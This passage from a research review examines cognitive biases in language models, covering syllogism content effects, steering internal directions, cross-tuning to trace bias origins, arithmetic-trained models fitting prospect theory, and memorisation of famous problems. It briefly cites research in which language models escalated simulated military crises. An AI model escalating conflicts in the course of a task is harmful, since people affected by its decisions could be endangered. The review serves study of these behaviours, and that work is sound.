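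Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with the premises swapped, one with nonsense words ("all calculators are machines" became "all blargs are zimons"), and one with both changes. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points less accurate when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 99.6% of all the problems right.

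Much of the average gap may not come from belief, because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they "conflict". A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore be right 78% of the time in the first group and 26% in the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments and scoring 82% in the first group and 35% in the second.

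Two models had gaps in the opposite direction, and both tended to answer "valid". Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones. The problem also doesn't affect the near-zero gaps of the best models, since those models got almost everything right.

### Validity and plausibility inside the network

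Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the content effect inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. These numbers work like coordinates, so a researcher can look for a direction in which the state moves when the model's judgement changes. They did this in four steps:

1. They gave the model syllogisms and recorded its state at each layer just before it answered.
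2. They averaged the states that came before "valid", averaged those that came before "invalid", and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a validity direction.
3. They repeated this with single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model had to call true or false. This gave a plausibility direction.
4. They measured how closely the two directions lined up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

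In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The validity direction's similarity to two comparison directions, one for harmful versus harmless requests and one for broader versus narrower terms, was only −0.17 to 0.13.

They then changed the models' states to see whether the directions affected the answers. Adding the plausibility direction while a model was judging an argument could turn "invalid" into "valid", and subtracting it could do the opposite. In every model except Qwen3-4B, this reversed more than three-quarters of the judgements at one or more layers. The validity direction could likewise change whether a model called a statement true.

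Models whose two directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was on average about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises.

The overlap can't explain why the content effect was much smaller with step-by-step working, because the two directions were about as similar with it as without it. The similarity may also partly reflect a general readiness to agree, since "valid" and "true" both express approval and the measurements come from just before the model gives its verdict. The two comparison tasks don't fully rule this out.

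### Less biased but no better at logic

To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's states over all the validity questions and subtracted the average over all the true-or-false questions. They added 1.5 times this difference to the model's state at one layer, which they chose because it gave good results. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. It still made about as many mistakes, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable. An experiment with equal-value gambles could have shown only that the model had become more consistent.

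To correct a model, Valentino and colleagues averaged its states before right answers, subtracted the average before wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference to its state. In the smallest Llama model they tested, accuracy rose from 58% to 74%. But no fixed multiple helped Llama 3.2 3B, because shifting its state one way improved its accuracy on valid arguments and reduced it on invalid ones, while shifting it the other way did the opposite.

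They solved this by choosing the direction separately for each argument. A program compared the model's state with stored states from labelled examples, guessed from the nearest ones whether the argument was valid, and pushed the model's state in the corresponding direction. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. The model's internal state evidently contained information about validity that the model had not used in its answers. But the program had learned to read that information from labelled syllogisms, so the improvement was not due to the model alone.

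### Turning words into letters inside the model

Maraia and colleagues tried to make a model process an argument about flowers as if letters replaced its content words. They paired 2,780 English syllogisms with lettered versions and recorded the model's states for both. At each of several middle layers, they trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to predict the state for the lettered version from the state for the worded one. The model processes each new argument twice. The Abstractors make their predictions from the first pass, and the method blends the predicted states into the model's own during the second.

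The Abstractors raised the average score for accuracy and low bias from 58 to 97 across six models. Although they were trained only on English, they also raised the average from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

Abstraction alone probably doesn't explain these gains. With letters in place of words, the unmodified models were right only 83% to 94% of the time, and all six did better on ordinary English arguments once the Abstractors were running. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 83% on letters and about 96% on English with the Abstractors. If the Abstractors had only imitated the lettered versions, they should have copied the mistakes too. But Maraia and colleagues used as targets only lettered arguments that the model had judged correctly, and they trained the Abstractors to keep valid and invalid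 arguments apart, so the networks learned something about validity itself.

The lettered versions removed nearly all of the content effect, as they should, but didn't make the models reliable. Mistral-7B accepted every valid argument written in letters and also about 30% of the invalid ones. Payne's formal prompts, with three short sums and a tie, were too easy to expose errors like these.

A more dependable approach is to use the language model only to translate syllogisms into logical form and a conventional program to do the logic. SemEval, a yearly language-processing competition series, had a 2026 task on separating logical form from content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) converted each syllogism into its formal pattern and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid ones, which earned a perfect score on the main English test. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that a small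 Qwen model had a large content effect when it judged syllogisms itself but was useful as a translator for a logic program. Like probability canonicalization, this approach makes the system more reliable but does not show that the language model has become less biased.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had the model make the judgement itself but fine-tuned it on syllogisms that used placeholders instead of naming real things. The model reached 96.3% accuracy.

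The competition's scores need some care, because the formula punishes small biases heavily. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives it,

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

When accuracy and content effect are both measured in percentage points, a system with 96% accuracy scores 96 if its content effect is 0 and about 57 if the effect is 1. On a small test, a few chance errors could move the effect from 0 to 1.

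### When abstraction makes a problem harder

If belief were the only thing that mattered, accuracy on meaningless content should fall between accuracy on believable and unbelievable content. Ozeki and colleagues tested this with syllogisms about obligations, such as whether a student who must submit assignments is in her first year. Some fitted common sense, some contradicted it and some used invented words. The models answered directly:

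| Model | Fits common sense | Contradicts it | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Phi-4 | 79.4% | 68.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 66.9% | 41.3% |

Three of the five models were least accurate on arguments with invented words, and Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on them. So familiar content can help a model follow an argument, although it can also mislead the model.

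Problems in made-up words can be harder for models even when the words are defined. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) gave four models problems about family relationships, either in ordinary terms or in made-up terms with definitions. When they answered without visible working, all four got more of the ordinary versions right. Letting them reason first often narrowed the gap. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) may explain part of that benefit. Planning puzzles about blocks became much harder when their terms were renamed, but reasoning models did better than others and seemed to build new internal representations of the renamed terms as they worked.

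Suppressing content inside a model can also lower its accuracy on some tasks. When Maraia and colleagues left their Abstractors running during general exam questions, accuracy fell, more so in subjects such as geography and biology than in algebra and formal logic. Valentino and colleagues' correction lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 92% to 86% on a test in which a model has to identify when formal logic leads to a conclusion that conflicts with the facts.

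## Where the biases come from

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that training text leads models to mix up validity and plausibility. Training text could also explain framing effects. A bias could enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. It could also reflect the difficulty of calculating expected values, or come from published psychology experiments in the training data.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

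Models from different developers usually differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so comparing finished models can't show which stage produced a bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the two stages by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data. OLMo's fine-tuning data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's, called Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

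Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset, which gives four combinations. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They then scored the 12 resulting models for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Scores in that collection range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shows the bias in the direction expected of people.

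If fine-tuning data produces the biases, an OLMo model and a T5 model that both learned from Tulu-2 should have similar scores. If pretraining produces them, two OLMo models should be similar whichever dataset they learned from. To compare these possibilities, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and measured how well the points fell into groups. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group, then

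s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and an average near 0 means that they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned.

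The groups still overlap heavily, since even 0.104 is close to 0. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart, on average, than models with the same pretraining. Changing only the random seed sometimes made a large difference. OLMo's score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 in its three Tulu-2 versions.

"Pretraining" here also includes more than the training text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, so the swap can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the network trained on it. Llama 2 and Mistral are a closer match, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each.

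### Framing and loss aversion in the swapped models

The scores for individual biases don't all follow the overall pattern. These are the results for the two most relevant to risky choice:

| Pretrained model | Fine-tuning data | Framing score, three seeds | Loss aversion score, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 |
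| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 |
| T5 | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 |

Framing and loss aversion may well have different origins, even though prospect theory includes both. Every OLMo model has a higher framing score than every T5 model, regardless of fine-tuning data. For loss aversion, every Tulu-2 model scores higher than every Flan model. However, a clean split in one of 32 biases could be luck, and the original OLMo model, which was also fine-tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02 for loss aversion.

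Fine-tuning may also contribute more to the framing effect than the overall conclusion suggests. Flan-T5, which its developers made by fine-tuning T5 on Flan, had a framing score of 0.44, higher than all six T5 models in the table. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues had used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained only a relatively small set of added parameters. More thorough fine-tuning on the same kind of data may have strengthened the effect.

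On one measure of belief bias, which is similar to the content effect, the pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After the developers' own fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and +0.50. A bias that comes from pretraining might be expected to appear before fine-tuning, but Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. Another explanation for the near-zero scores is that the pretrained models could hardly do the task. On a general exam with four options per question, they scored 28.6% and 23.0%, about as well as guessing, and a model that guesses shows no consistent bias.

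The models answer this test's framing items with a rating on a scale, not a choice between gambles. They are also small and old by current standards, and the experiment covers only fine-tuning on example answers. Developers now often add further training stages, such as rewarding a model for solving problems correctly.

### Fine-tuning for reasoning

Ge and colleagues give fine-tuning a larger role. Based on their Olmo results, they suggest that reasoning and conversational models start to differ in the first stage of fine-tuning, the supervised stage, in which a model learns from example answers.

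This needn't contradict the cross-tuning results. Tulu-2 and Flan are both general instruction-following datasets, so swapping them may change little. Replacing either with thousands of long worked solutions would be a much bigger change. A cross-tuning experiment could include such a dataset to test whether OLMo's framing score stays high after training that teaches it to calculate.

### A model trained only on equations

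Some human-like patterns may arise without language. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations of the kind used to calculate expected value, such as "0.5\*100=+50". The Llama 3 model they also tested has 70 billion parameters. Arithmetic-GPT's vocabulary consisted of numbers and symbols, so its training data contained no stories, words for winning or losing, or human choices.

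Zhu and colleagues varied the numbers in the equations. In the uniform version, every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, as was every amount from 0 to 300. In the realistic version, most probabilities were near 0 or 1, as in the phrases English speakers use to describe chances, and most amounts were small, as in payments from British bank accounts.

They then compared the model with people in three steps:

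1. They gave the trained model the expected-value sum for each of two gambles, and for the difference between them, and recorded its internal state each time. Each state is a list of 320 numbers.
2. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict from these numbers what share of people had chosen each gamble.
3. They measured how much of the variation in people's choices the predictions explained.

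The largest set of human choices, called choices13k, covers about 13,000 problems and 15,000 people. For this set, the results were as follows:

| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained, all problems | Variation explained, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
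| Llama 3's internal states, gambles in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3's internal states, gambles as equations | 63.6% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3's own choices, gambles in words | 14.2% | Not reported |
| Prospect theory, fitted to the choices | 51.5% | Not reported |

(The held-out column is the stricter test, because the regression had not seen those problems. The two columns also use slightly different methods, so the untrained model's higher figure there doesn't mean that it improved.)

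Learning arithmetic made a large difference, but using realistic numbers added only 1.5 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues removed the correct answers from the realistic equations, the score fell from 70.8% to 61.4%. So practice with the sums seems to matter, as well as exposure to the numbers.

### Predicting people without choosing like them

These results don't show that Arithmetic-GPT is biased, because the second step, the regression, adds information about people. Suppose a model's internal state contained just two accurate facts about a gamble, its expected value and its chance of winning. If people are keener on long shots than expected value would justify, the regression can learn to raise its prediction when the chance of winning is low, and so would predict the human bias even though the model's internal state is unbiased.

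Arithmetic-GPT only completed equations; it never chose between gambles. With realistic numbers, it gave the correct expected value a probability of 98% on average.

When Llama 3 was given the same gambles in words, its internal states explained 66.2% of the variation in people's choices, while its own choices explained only 14.2%. The model evidently had information useful for predicting people's choices but didn't choose as they did.

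Llama 3's internal states also predicted people's choices better when the gambles were given in words than when they were given as equations, especially on held-out problems. A smaller set of risky choices gave a similar result, 55.7% for words against 34.8% for equations. But equations did better by about 3 points in one of two sets of choices between earlier and later payments. The two formats also differ in more than language, since the words described the gambles roughly as people had seen them, while the equations had already turned them into expected-value sums.

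More direct evidence comes from how Arithmetic-GPT represents numbers. Zhu and colleagues compressed its internal states for different probabilities onto a single line and looked at the spacing. For the version trained on realistic numbers, the spacing resembled a standard formula for the decision weights in prospect theory:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The best fit was γ = 0.58, close to an estimate of 0.61 for people choosing between gains. With γ = 0.58, a 10% chance counts as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 68%. The spacing of amounts also resembled prospect theory's value function.

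The distortions may arise because a model trained mostly on small amounts has to tell them apart more precisely, so it represents 10 and 20 as further apart than 210 and 220. The version trained on uniformly distributed numbers had weaker distortions but predicted people's choices almost as well, so the distortions can't explain most of the model's predictive success.

The curves are evidence against the idea that only language could produce anything like prospect theory in a model. They are less informative about framing effects, because Zhu and colleagues didn't give the model two descriptions of the same outcomes. A curved value function alone wouldn't explain why a model treats the same outcome as 200 lives saved in one prompt and 400 lives lost in another.

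### Gambles without risk

Zhu and colleagues suggest that many of people's departures from expected value could come from errors in calculating it. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested a related idea on people by removing the risk from gambles but keeping the work of valuing them.

He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each held $25 and 10 that were empty. Under one rule, a person received the contents of one box picked at random, which is a 90% chance of $25. Under the other, the person received the average of all the boxes, 0.9 × $25 = $22.50, for certain. He calls this second version a deterministic mirror. Anyone who understands the mirror should value it at $22.50, however much they dislike risk.

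With ordinary gambles, people tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. For losses, they tend to take risks when the chance of losing is large and avoid them when it is small. Prospect theory explains this fourfold pattern mainly through decision weights. Oprea found the same pattern for mirrors, about 97% as strong as for gambles. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though the mirrors people turned down couldn't have lost them money. People who departed further from expected value with gambles, in the direction prospect theory predicts, also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62).

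Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity, meaning the difficulty of combining many parts into a single value. He doesn't think arithmetic mistakes fully explain it, because the patterns remained when he made the sums easier by using four boxes instead of 100.

Complexity could explain why conversational models did much worse in Ge and colleagues' experiment when they had to work from a list of past payoffs, but it less easily explains o3's choices in Payne's military stories, where o3 had already done the calculation.

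### Complexity or confusion

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (2025) that Oprea's participants were confused. Three-quarters made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Most of the rest valued mirrors at their expected value and gambles as prospect theory predicts.

Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose that people who don't understand the task pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random. Their answers will average $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 (worth $2.50) and far too low for a 90% chance (worth $22.50), so they will appear to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Confusion does seem to have been common, because 21% of participants valued a strictly worse option above a better one, such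 as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to train participants, and that their error rate dropped sharply as they went along. He also noted that the critics had used medians. Even among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of individual departures were in that direction.

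That last figure is inconclusive, because random answers would produce a similar one. If answers are spread evenly between $0 and $25, 90% of them will be too high for a prospect worth $2.50, and 75% will be too high for one worth $6.25. Averages are also more sensitive than medians to a few careless answers. The answers from people who made no errors therefore support Banki and colleagues more than Oprea, though a minority of these people may really have found the mirrors hard to value.

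Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that even if Oprea's results held up, complexity would help to explain prospect theory's patterns rather than replace them. Kahneman and Tversky based the value function partly on how people perceive things like brightness and temperature, and never claimed that its effects were rational or limited to risk.

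The dispute matters for language models because a good fit to prospect theory can have different causes. A model might represent amounts nonlinearly, make errors when combining them, or often answer at random on a scale where random answers resemble human ones. Random answers can't explain Payne's framing scores, though, because a model that picked randomly from his three options would take the same average risk in both frames and score about zero.

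Mirrors would also be a useful test for language models. If a model is asked to value a guaranteed payment of 90% of $25, the correct answer is $22.50, and its attitude to risk can't explain any other answer.

### Famous problems and edited ones

A model might also, as Binz and Schulz warned, be repeating the usual answer to a famous problem. Imperatrice and colleagues looked for signs of this in October 2026 by giving Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, both well-known problems and edited versions of them. In the two framing problems, the loss frame shifted Jev's probabilities in opposite directions. The first two columns of figures are approximate, because they come from working back from the confidence levels that Jev returned:

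| Version | Probability of the certain option, gain frame | Probability of the certain option, loss frame | Change in probability of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 95% | About 60% | +34 points |
| Edited | About 69% | About 79% | −11 points |

Both shifts kept their direction when the options swapped order. We might expect opposite shifts if Jev had learned the usual human response to the famous problem rather than a general tendency to take risks when facing losses.

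Jev's answers to another well-known problem changed even more. The problem describes a person and asks which is more probable: that she has a certain job, or that she has the job and also belongs to an activist group. The combination can't be more probable than the job alone, since

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

but people often choose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version.

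Imperatrice and colleagues do not conclude that Jev had memorised the original. In 30 further scenarios, Jev was wrong in 54% of the runs, but it was always right in 11 scenarios and always wrong in nine, so it could apply the rule to some unfamiliar cases. In two scenarios, switching the order of the answers changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Because Jev's results varied so much, its performance on a single edited problem could differ from its performance on the original for many reasons. The framing test also had only one edited version.

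Other edited problems gave no sign of memorisation. Jev answered three reworded trick questions correctly every time. In both the original and edited sunk-cost problems, which ask whether to keep investing in a poor project, money already spent made Jev lean slightly more towards investing. The increase was about 5 to 6 percentage points in the original version and 9 in the edited one.

Memorisation could also affect a model's answers differently on different tests. Texts about the conjunction problem usually explain the correct answer, so a model that has learned from them may look more rational than it is. The disease problem has no correct answer, and texts about it usually report that most people switch options when the wording changes. A model that has learned from these texts may copy the switch and seem more prone to the human bias than it is. A model could therefore pass one famous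 test and fail another without weighing the probabilities in either.

### What new stories can rule out

Payne's scenarios were new, and the models' risk-taking varied between them, which counts against a single memorised rule such as "gamble when losing". But he hasn't ruled out that models learned a separate pattern for each kind of story. Their training text probably contains many accounts of teams that attack when behind, workers who seek security when jobs are scarce, and diplomats who try to avoid war. A model could apply these patterns to a new story without reasoning about its payoffs. It would then take big risks in the championship story and few in the others, which is roughly what Payne found.

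Payne gives a similar explanation, that diplomatic language makes models act responsibly. But he also mentions early research in which Rivera and colleagues warned of language models escalating simulated military crises. If diplomatic language were enough to prevent escalation, those models should have been cautious too. Later fine-tuning may have made models more reluctant to use force, or the simulations may have given them better reasons to use it.

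An invented sport could help show whether a model understands the situation or is repeating a learned pattern. Suppose the rules award the title to whichever team keeps the ball longest in the last two minutes, even if it is behind on points. A model that works from the rules would have the losing team keep the ball, while one that has only learned that losing teams attack would have it attack.

### Looking for frames inside a model

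Researchers can't tell from outputs alone whether a frame changes how a model represents a decision or only which answer it gives, so some have looked at internal states. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched these states for directions that correspond to four families of bias, including errors of judgement such as anchoring. They gave large Llama and Qwen models pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair encouraged a mental shortcut, for instance by saying that similar past cases are a reliable guide, and the other warned against it. A simple classifier using the model's internal state distinguished the two kinds of prompt 97.8% of the time.

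This shows that the models' internal states reflected the advice, but not necessarily that the classifier had found a bias. The prompts contained opposite statements, so processing their meaning would produce different internal states even if the advice did not affect the model's answers.

Changing the states is a better test. When Huang and colleagues shifted them along these directions, a method called steering, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, so the directions had some influence on behaviour. Steering barely reduced Llama's performance on other tasks, but steering to correct errors of judgement lowered Qwen's by up to 19 percentage points, so in Qwen it affected more than the bias.

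The directions in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. Each network develops its own internal coordinates during training, so even directions with the same meaning could look unrelated, and the low similarity isn't evidence that the two models represent bias differently.

Hwang and colleagues studied framing more directly, using their retold dilemmas and legal cases. Stressing immediate or long-term consequences changed 23% to 38% of the three small models' decisions, while ordinary paraphrases changed 16% to 23%.

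To follow a decision through a model, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats the state at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and shows which words the model would be most likely to produce from it. The states in cases where the frame changed the decision differed from those in other cases mainly in the middle-to-late layers. For frames about time, the words included "immediate" and "instantly". For frames that emphasised values, the words had no clear theme, although these frames changed the most decisions.

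Part of this result follows from the method. Hwang and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the final answer had changed, so the two groups had to differ by the last layer. But the groups differed little in earlier layers, which suggests that these models take in the story in a similar way and diverge when they turn it into a choice. An earlier effect remains possible, because the logit lens can miss information that a model hasn't yet put in a form close to words.

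Their remedy, VALIGN, gives the model a stable set of values to refer to, steers its internal states towards decisions that fit those values, and removes the components that respond to time frames and vividness. It reduced changes of decision for every kind of frame and in every model they tested, whereas general instructions and an existing steering method had not. Some of the improvement may come from the supplied values, which give the model a firmer basis for choosing, as a stated goal does in a gamble.

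Neither study compared gains with losses, but Bertolazzi and colleagues' method for validity and plausibility could be adapted to do so. Researchers would find the direction that separates problems worded as lives saved from the same problems worded as deaths, then add it to a model's internal state while it considers a neutrally worded choice. If the model then switched between the certain option and the gamble, they would have found a direction through which the frame can affect the decision. OLMo would be a good model to start with because its developers publish both the model and its training data. Repeating the test before and after fine-tuning could show at which stage of training the direction begins to influence choices.
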